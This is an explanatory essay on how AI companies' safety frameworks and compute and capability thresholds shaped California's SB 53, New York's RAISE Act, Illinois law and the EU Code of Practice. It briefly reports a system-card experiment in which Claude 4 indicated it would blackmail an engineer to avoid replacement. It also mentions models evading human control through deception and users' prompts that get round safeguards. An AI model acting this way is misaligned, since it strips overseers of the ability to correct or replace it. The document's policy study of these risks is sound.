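# How AI Companies' Risk Concepts and Safety Frameworks Became Templates for AI Law

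## Company safety documents, and the laws that borrowed from them

Since 2025, three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI systems, and the European Union has set similar rules. Much of the vocabulary in these laws, and some of their mechanisms, comes from safety frameworks, the policies AI companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others had published frameworks describing how they would test their models for severe dangers and what they would do if they found any. Legislators then made these frameworks a legal requirement. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the California law as an attempt to convert "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into public accountability.

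California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois has the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The European Union has the AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice. Judging whether the borrowing was wise requires knowing what lawmakers took and from whom. This can be hard to tell, because a law and a company policy may be similar either because one copied the other or because both were responses to the same events.

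### Terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data that can be used for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The US laws repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run many chips at once.

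A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its analysis of SB 53 that progress in AI has come mostly from putting more resources into training. Frontier models therefore tend to be those trained with the most compute.

The legal terms differ mainly in what happens to a company that falls short. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required, so a company that breaks one risks its reputation but no fine. Six companies made such commitments at the White House in September 2026, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took these as a sign that the federal government would stick to self-regulation. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and the state can enforce it. Under SB 53, California's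 attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

A code of practice explains how a company can meet duties that a statute states only in general terms. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice describes how to do this, and a developer may sign it to show that it complies. A technical standard is a specification for building, testing or managing something, which experts agree on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Standards are usually voluntary until a statute or contract refers to them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but lets the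 developer choose which standards to use.

### From model cards to state law

- January 2019: Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto propose the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses and test results.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from an AI company.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.
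- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53.
- June 2025: A group of experts that Newsom convened publishes its report on frontier AI policy.
- July 2025: The European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
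- 27 March 2026: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the final version of the RAISE Act.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord with the White House.

Safety frameworks spread through the industry before the first state law. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that followed Anthropic with similar frameworks. State laws then spread too, and added some requirements. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that Illinois was the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The RAISE Act and most of the Illinois provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Statutes did not replace voluntary commitments everywhere, and the federal government was again collecting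 such commitments exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53.

### Four ways to borrow

A law can borrow a term from companies without borrowing anything else. AI companies and the researchers around them were already using "frontier model" when California's legislators adopted the term in SB 53 and defined it as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Whether the law covers a model depends on that definition, regardless of whether its developer calls it "frontier".

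A law can also borrow a trigger, the condition that switches duties on. In SB 53 the trigger is the same figure of 10^26 operations, which has mixed origins. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, traces the compute thresholds in US bills to Biden's executive order, so the number reached California through that order, whatever companies contributed to it. Anthropic's own framework based its trigger on what a model can do, whatever its size. SB 53 uses that kind of trigger indirectly, by requiring large developers to describe the thresholds of dangerous ability that they have chosen themselves.

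The third thing lawmakers borrowed was the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers issued one with each major model before any law required it. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" when a frontier model comes out, and the text of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows a developer to put the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The legislature thus accepted the companies' existing format and set minimum contents for it. Its analysts were already using such documents as evidence. The Assembly committee's analysis cites the system card for Claude 4, in which Anthropic recounts an experiment where the model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer after learning that he or she was about to replace it.

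Finally, a law can order a company to follow the rules it wrote for itself. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model before release. Skipping that test would have embarrassed the company before the act, but it can now bring a penalty. A rival whose framework provides only for in-house tests can lawfully skip outside testing. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

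These borrowings differ in how much control the legislature keeps. It still writes the definition when it borrows a term, but when it adopts a company's rules, the company writes the content. The company may write those rules cautiously once it knows that a prosecutor will read them.

### How to show descent

Similarities between a statute and a company policy are easy to find but hard to interpret. The most direct evidence of borrowing is a statement by someone involved about where an idea came from. When it released the third version of its RSP, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the principles behind companies' voluntary standards, including its own, "have helped to inform the development of early AI policy". It cited SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code as examples of governments starting to require such frameworks.

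"Helped to inform" is a modest claim that leaves room for many other influences. Anthropic also had an interest in making it, since the same post says the company had hoped from the outset that policies like its own might inform AI laws. It was assessing its own plan and judged that this part had worked. In its favour, it also reported failures, including its hope that its thresholds would create agreement about risk. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, make a stronger claim than Anthropic, calling company frameworks "a foundation for frontier AI regulation globally".

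In the findings that open SB 53, the legislature gives its reasons for the act. It states that the major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers report consistently enough, so reporting must become mandatory. This is strong evidence of borrowing, because a legislature has no obvious reason to exaggerate its debt to the companies it regulates. But the finding names no company, and in a separate finding the legislature credits Newsom's expert group with sound principles. The findings therefore establish that California's duty descends from company practice in general, but not whose document mattered most or how much of the idea came through the experts' report.

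Ideas for legislation can also shape company policies. Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of nonbinding public goals, and Anthropic says the idea borrows from the transparency approach it had been advocating for legislation. CSIS describes the whole process as a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies, which seems right and casts doubt on any simple account of who borrowed from whom.

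Matching text is also evidence of borrowing, and it is strongest where the matching part is arbitrary. Two drafters may well decide independently that developers should assess risks, but they are much less likely to both choose 10^26 operations as a threshold. By this test, some states clearly borrowed from others. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that later amendments replaced much of the act's text with that of California's similar law and adopted California's definition of covered models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini likewise finds that Illinois largely modelled its act on the other two, apart from the audits.

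The match between a company document and a statute is looser, with more shared terms and structure than shared sentences. CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. All nine contain the same four obligations to have a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them and publish the framework. Every text except Anthropic's proposal also calls for security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it secures them. That clause, at least, did not come from Anthropic's proposal, though it could have come from the company's RSP, which covered the theft of weights.

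Ideas could have travelled from a research institute to California law through the people who reviewed a policy report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, lists Markus Anderljung of GovAI and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the reviewers of its draft, and SB 53 cites the working group. However, reviewers only comment on a draft, and other people decide which suggestions to keep.

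The people who work on these frameworks and laws form a small circle and move around within it, so their agreement on where the laws came from is not quite independent confirmation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer and eleven further authors, lists where the contributors have gone since. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also an author of the California report, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. These moves came after the work, so they are not evidence that a company shaped it. Sophie Williams of GovAI, another author, also co-wrote the assessment that calls company frameworks a foundation for regulation.

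Timing, which many accounts rely on, proves little by itself. Anthropic published its framework in 2023 and California passed its law in 2025, but a common cause could have produced the same order. According to CSIS, safety was at the top of the agenda for both policymakers and developers in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. A company can adopt a policy as soon as its managers agree on one, whereas California's law came only after a vetoed bill, an expert report and a second bill. The company would probably have come first even if nobody had copied anything. Companies also write with future laws in mind. Anthropic published its proposed framework while the main state bills were under discussion, and meant it to inform them.

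The order in which laws passed can mislead about which one borrowed from the other. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but the final New York text follows California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this happened because Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it.

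There is also a selection effect. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo annual independent audits. CSIS finds the same pattern more widely. The heaviest proposals failed, while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. If legislators draft many kinds of bill and only those close to existing practice pass, the resulting laws will resemble company policy whether or not their drafters copied it. Timing is more useful for ruling out possible sources, because a law cannot have borrowed from a document written after it.

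One view is that lawmakers borrowed expertise they lacked from AI companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) comes close to this view in calling mandated transparency the right starting point. Another view is that lawmakers also inherited the companies' blind spots. Howell (2026) gives a reason to worry about this in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that the risks in industries that apply AI matter as much as those of frontier models.

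## The frontier model as a legal category

People spoke of an AI "frontier" for years before anyone defined it. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the term's history, found "frontier AI" in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, where it meant little more than advanced research. The term became associated with danger in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as advanced foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

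### The July 2023 paper

"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, or evading human control. In its view, no model then in use had such capabilities, but rules should be in place for the next generation. The definition left out specialised models, such as one that searches for toxic molecules, on the grounds that more targeted laws could deal with people who knowingly build them.

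"Frontier AI Regulation" based its case for special rules on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, because particular skills sometimes jump even while a model's overall performance improves smoothly with scale. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, because users keep finding prompts that get round them. Models also spread quickly. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. A regulator who waits until a hospital or a power company adopts a model may therefore be too late, so the paper concluded that rules should begin during development.

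In "Frontier AI Regulation", Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for rules on frontier models: a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply, possibly including licences. SB 53 follows the paper most closely on the second, with public reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It does not require licences, and it lets each developer set the standards in its own framework, although Anderljung and colleagues had argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

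Eight of the paper's 24 authors worked at AI developers: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere's research lab. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes, including GovAI, and two were at a law firm. The paper notes that its listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

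Critics soon objected to the industry's role. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked for evidence that OpenAI had coined it. The first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI.

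Stilgoe was probably wrong about who coined the phrase, given the uses from 2018, but his claim about the agenda was stronger. Within three weeks of the paper's publication, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it explained the new name in almost the same words as a GovAI post about the paper. Frontier AI was then the subject of the Bletchley summit. Stilgoe thought the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary" and crowded out issues such as policing and workers' rights. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this complaint. They wrote that frontier rules should be only one part of AI policy and warned of regulatory capture, in which rules that depend on industry's expertise come to favour industry.

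### From dangerous ability to a number

The paper admitted that its definition was too imprecise for a statute. Developers need to know before training whether the rules will apply to a model, but they can test what it can do only once it exists. If dangerous abilities arise unpredictably, as the paper argued, it is even harder to know in advance which models the definition will cover. An appendix therefore proposed a simpler threshold of 10^26 FLOP, an amount of computation it estimated would cost around $100 million or more. It also suggested using the same figure as an exemption, so that small and academic developers would know for certain that they were not covered.

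Three months later, Executive Order 14110 used both approaches. Its main definition, of a "dual-use foundation model", lists dangerous abilities in wording strikingly close to the paper's. Both texts mention non-experts who might "design" and "synthesize" weapons, and the evasion of human control "through means of deception". That last phrase is distinctive enough that the order's drafters probably drew on the paper, or on an earlier draft used for both texts.

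The shared figure of 10^26 is weaker evidence, because anyone who wanted a round number above the training compute of every existing model would have picked it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with about 2 x 10^25 operations.

The order used that number as a placeholder to determine which companies had to report to the government until the Department of Commerce wrote a better criterion. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then California's legislators had used the placeholder in SB 1047. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares two versions of that bill. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have included efficient models as training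 methods improved. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would instead have exempted more models as computation became cheaper.

SB 53 has neither clause. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. SB 53, which he signed a year later, nevertheless uses the same threshold, and late amendments removed foundation models below it from the bill's scope.

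| Text | Compute line | What else decides coverage | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Nothing, for the reporting duty | Department of Commerce |
| SB 1047, final version (2024, vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million; separate lines for fine-tuned versions | A state agency, from 2027 |
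| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties | The legislature |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | The developer can rebut the presumption; the Commission can designate other models | European Commission |

The European threshold is a tenth of California's. A model that crosses it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as test results and the number of users. California provides for neither rebuttal nor designation. Maldonado reports that Illinois and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives also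 use California's definition.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Outsiders can estimate which side of the line a model falls on from two numbers. One is how many of the model's parameters, or weights, are active when it processes a piece of text. The other is how many tokens, meaning words or parts of words, the developer trained it on. The usual formula is:

training compute in FLOP = 6 x active parameters x training tokens

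The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per token for each active parameter. Multiplying by the parameter and adding the result takes two, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

A very large model might have 10^12 (a trillion) active parameters and 1.5 x 10^13 training tokens, about the amount of text that Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives for leading models. Its training compute would be 6 x 10^12 x 1.5 x 10^13 = 9 x 10^25 operations, which is nine times Europe's threshold but just short of California's. With about 11% more text, it would reach California's threshold too.

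The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on an earlier model called V3. By DeepSeek's published figures, V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the active parameters by the tokens and by six gives about 3.3 x 10^24 operations for V3's pretraining (the initial training on text), which is a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. SB 53 would also count the further training that turned V3 into R1, but that training would have needed about 29 times as much computation as V3's pretraining for R1 to reach California's threshold.

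Yet the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named R1 in its analysis of SB 53 as one of four examples of modern frontier models. Another of the four, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is probably below the bill's threshold too, since Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 3.4 x 10^25 operations. The committee used "frontier model" in the ordinary sense of a leading model, while the bill defined the term by the amount of computation used in training. The analysis also gives SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations per second, although the threshold was a total number of operations. These slips are small, but they suggest that the committee had not checked the threshold against the models it named.

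### Distillation, further training and computation at the time of use

R1 fell below the line because DeepSeek trained it efficiently. Developers can also get ability from sources that a count of training operations misses.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Anderljung and colleagues describe an early example from March 2023, when Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning a LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them.

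Maldonado groups distillation with other ways of shrinking a model, such as pruning, which removes some of the parameters. SB 53 probably treats the two differently. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the compute count includes the original training run and any later changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". A pruned version of a covered model should therefore keep the full count, but a distilled model that a developer trained from scratch should not inherit it, because nobody modified the larger model to make it.

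Openly released models create another gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 x 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company trains it further with 5 x 10^25. The total is over 10^26, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, and neither company has. Under a literal reading, this would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. The 2023 paper anticipated the problem and suggested some minimum rules for openly releasing models that fall one or two orders of magnitude below a threshold.

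SB 53 does expressly count reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and the developer rewards the successful ones. The trillion-parameter model above would exceed the threshold if its reinforcement learning used just over 10^25 operations. A developer may not know in advance how much reinforcement learning a model will need, so total compute is harder to predict than it was when pretraining accounted for nearly all of it.

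Training compute has also become a poorer guide to ability. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

The legal thresholds leave out computation at the time of use. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and more computation at that stage can improve the answers without any further training. The EU's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording can be read to cover reasoning. SB 53's definition has the same limit. Caputo was writing in early 2025, when there were reports that pretraining was reaching its limits, and Epoch AI thought later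 that year that OpenAI would probably return to larger training runs with GPT-6. But the objection holds even if pretraining keeps improving models, because computation at the time of use adds to their abilities. Lawmakers could have known this, since the 2023 paper had listed step-by-step reasoning and access to tools among the ways to improve a model after release.

### How many models are over the line

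No model had crossed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order, and some people still claim that none has. That claim has been out of date since February 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 x 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 x 10^26, is more speculative. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 x 10^26.

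At least two models exceed the 10^26 threshold, and a third probably does. The true number is almost certainly higher, because Epoch's itemised list stops in mid-2025 and developers often don't disclose training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. These are extrapolations from May 2025, and there seems to be no public count to check them against. SB 53 will not provide one, because it does not require transparency reports to include training compute.

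The same trend is stronger at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Better training methods also let developers build capable models below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models behind the frontier but also miss more of the capable ones, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

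### Compute as a first filter

The defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points, but argue that a law needs a simple way to decide which developers to look at, and that compute is the best one available. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that developers can measure training compute, estimate it before they start and report it in a form that others can verify, and that it is harder to manipulate than the alternatives. Anderljung and colleagues add that anyone who can afford so much computation can also afford to comply. A test for dangerous abilities has none of these advantages while a model is still being planned. The drawback is that compute is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and each step introduces errors.

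This is a good defence of a first filter if a further test follows it. In the EU, a developer above the cutoff can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can add a model below it. SB 53 has a second stage only for large developers above the cutoff, who must describe their own thresholds of dangerous ability. It only encourages developers below the cutoff to report safety incidents. California's cutoff therefore reliably spares small developers, as intended in the 2023 paper, but gives the public little assurance that it covers every dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

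The act instead provides for a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider thresholds in federal and international rules, whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify whether they are. The Assembly committee says the department may propose criteria based on a model's abilities instead of compute.

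But the department can only advise. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the scope by regulation, but the legislature removed that power in response to opponents' concerns, so any change now needs a new statute. An agency with that power might still have been slow. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports that the US Department of Transportation takes a year and a half on average to issue a rule. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would increase elevenfold in that time.

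## Capability thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk

Training compute determines which developers SB 53 covers, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous. To assess danger, the act relies on another idea from company policies, the capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to apply stronger safeguards. This promise is called an if-then commitment because it says that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place.

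### How a threshold works

A developer starts with a threat scenario, meaning a plausible route from its model to severe harm. For example, someone with an undergraduate degree in biology might try to produce a known pathogen. Most such people would probably fail, because laboratory work goes wrong in ways that textbooks don't explain. The developer then asks what capability a model would need to change that. It might be the ability to diagnose a failed experiment as well as an experienced colleague could.

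Developers have to test this indirectly, because they can't let volunteers make a pathogen. A developer might ask the model exam questions about laboratory faults, or compare how well people with and without the model carry out a harmless procedure. Such tests can underestimate a model, and users often get more out of it after release than its developer did. The developer therefore adds a safety margin by acting on a score somewhat lower than the one that would worry it. If the model scores above that threshold, it needs a particular safeguard, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of its weights. The developer has to delay release until the safeguard is ready, and in the worst cases stop training.

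The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced this kind of policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR proposed that developers say in advance which model abilities their existing protections could handle, and pause if a model went beyond those abilities. OpenAI still credits METR with the idea in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it wrote for California and the EU.

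Anthropic put the idea into practice that September with its RSP, which grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Anthropic recalls that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but chose to leave ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would apply the safeguard itself, and it hoped to use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

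OpenAI (2023) published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, that December. It tracked four kinds of danger (cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy), rated each "low", "medium", "high" or "critical", and gave a reason for each level. OpenAI would test a model before and after adding safeguards. It could release the model only if the score with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. OpenAI called its estimates of where the levels lay "speculative".

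Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. It calls this set a Critical Capability Level. Its level for weapons, for example, concerns models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm "at severe scale".

By December 2025, METR had compared twelve AI companies' safety policies. Nine used capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, although these were not all the same companies. The policies most often covered threats from biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

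### Capability, risk and safeguard level

These policies use similar labels for capabilities, risks and safeguards, which are different things. A capability is something a model can do. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the resulting harm, which also depend on who can use the model and what protections are in place. A safeguard level describes what the developer does to reduce the risk.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP names capabilities and safeguards separately. CBRN-3 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and ASL-3 is the set of safeguards that this ability requires. A model with the ability may pose little risk behind good filters, but if someone steals its weights, the risk rises even though the capability is unchanged.

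OpenAI's 2023 framework defined its levels mostly by what a model could do but called them risk levels, so the same model could be "high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. In the later version that METR compares, "High" and "Critical" are explicitly capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice goes back to the language of risk with its "systemic risk tiers", which developers must define in terms of model capabilities.

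### What legislators took, and what they left out

California's first attempt put a threshold into the statute itself. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 draft of SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" as one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model had such a capability or came close to it, allowing for a safety margin. If it couldn't, it had to put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down, and test the model after training. It also could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

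This was close to a complete if-then commitment in legal form. The bill changed a good deal before the legislature passed it, but the version Governor Newsom vetoed would still have banned commercial or public use where there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

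Capability thresholds came into SB 53 fairly late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a July hearing, lists them among the committee's amendments and attributes those amendments to the report by Newsom's expert group. The thresholds therefore seem to have reached the bill at least partly through the experts, rather than directly from a company. The amendments would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document what they did about it.

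The final act is looser. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how it applies safeguards based on the results and reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The act itself sets no threshold. Its rules on transparency reports require summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results, but no longer mention thresholds.

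The act also contains no general duty to stop. The July bill already allowed for the possibility that a developer would release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and would have required the developer to explain why. The final text dropped that requirement. In California, a developer must stop only if it has promised to do so in its own framework. OpenAI made such a promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, which rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

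The Code of Practice is stricter. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must explain why using these tiers keeps risk acceptable. It must also apply a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people circumvent. Its framework must outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

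Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine the risks to be acceptable. Otherwise they must first take measures, which can include withholding or recalling the model. This is a duty to stop, but the developer decides which risks are acceptable, and METR observed in March 2025 that there was no consensus on how to decide. Signing is also voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

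| | SB 1047, March 2024 draft | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the dangerous ability | The legislature | The developer | The developer, for risks that include four named in the Code |
| Safety margin | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
| Safeguards | Several listed in the bill | The developer describes its own | The developer chooses them, but they must make the risk acceptable |
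| Duty to stop | While an unreasonable risk remains | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Until the developer judges the risk acceptable |

California therefore left out something most of the companies had already accepted on paper. One can defend this choice, since a legislature that can't say where a threshold should be can hardly order companies to stop there. But the resulting law is weaker than the policies it drew on, at least as those policies stood in 2025. METR seems to think the legal minimum falls short. In November 2025, it published a template framework based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, and wrote that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels (METR, 2025).

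### The EU's four named risks

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
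- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a longer list that includes risks to public health and fundamental rights. They may use other criteria for those risks if capability tiers are unsuitable, but they must use tiers for the four named risks.

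Harmful manipulation is the only one of these risks with no counterpart in SB 53, and developers have struggled to define a threshold for it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, although the document is only a public summary of what OpenAI has prepared for the EU. OpenAI's 2023 framework did have tiers for this risk, and rated a model "high" if it could persuade people as effectively as someone capable of changing a whole country's opinions.

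### Catastrophic risk in SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 applies its duties to "catastrophic risk", and each part of the definition narrows it.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes remote possibilities. It must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, including models the company never releases. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be the only cause.

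The harm must involve over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage and losses, and it must arise from a single incident. Property can be intangible, such as data. The July draft had also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". Without those words, a model that stole $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds might fall outside the definition, despite a total loss of $2 billion.

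Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- Providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- Evading the control of its developer or user.

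The condition about human oversight greatly affects which cyberattacks the definition covers. The July version of the bill covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack. Under the final text, an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside the second item if a criminal directs the frontier model through each stage, however much damage results. Both the EU Code and OpenAI's tiers count help given to human attackers, so California's definition is narrower on this point.

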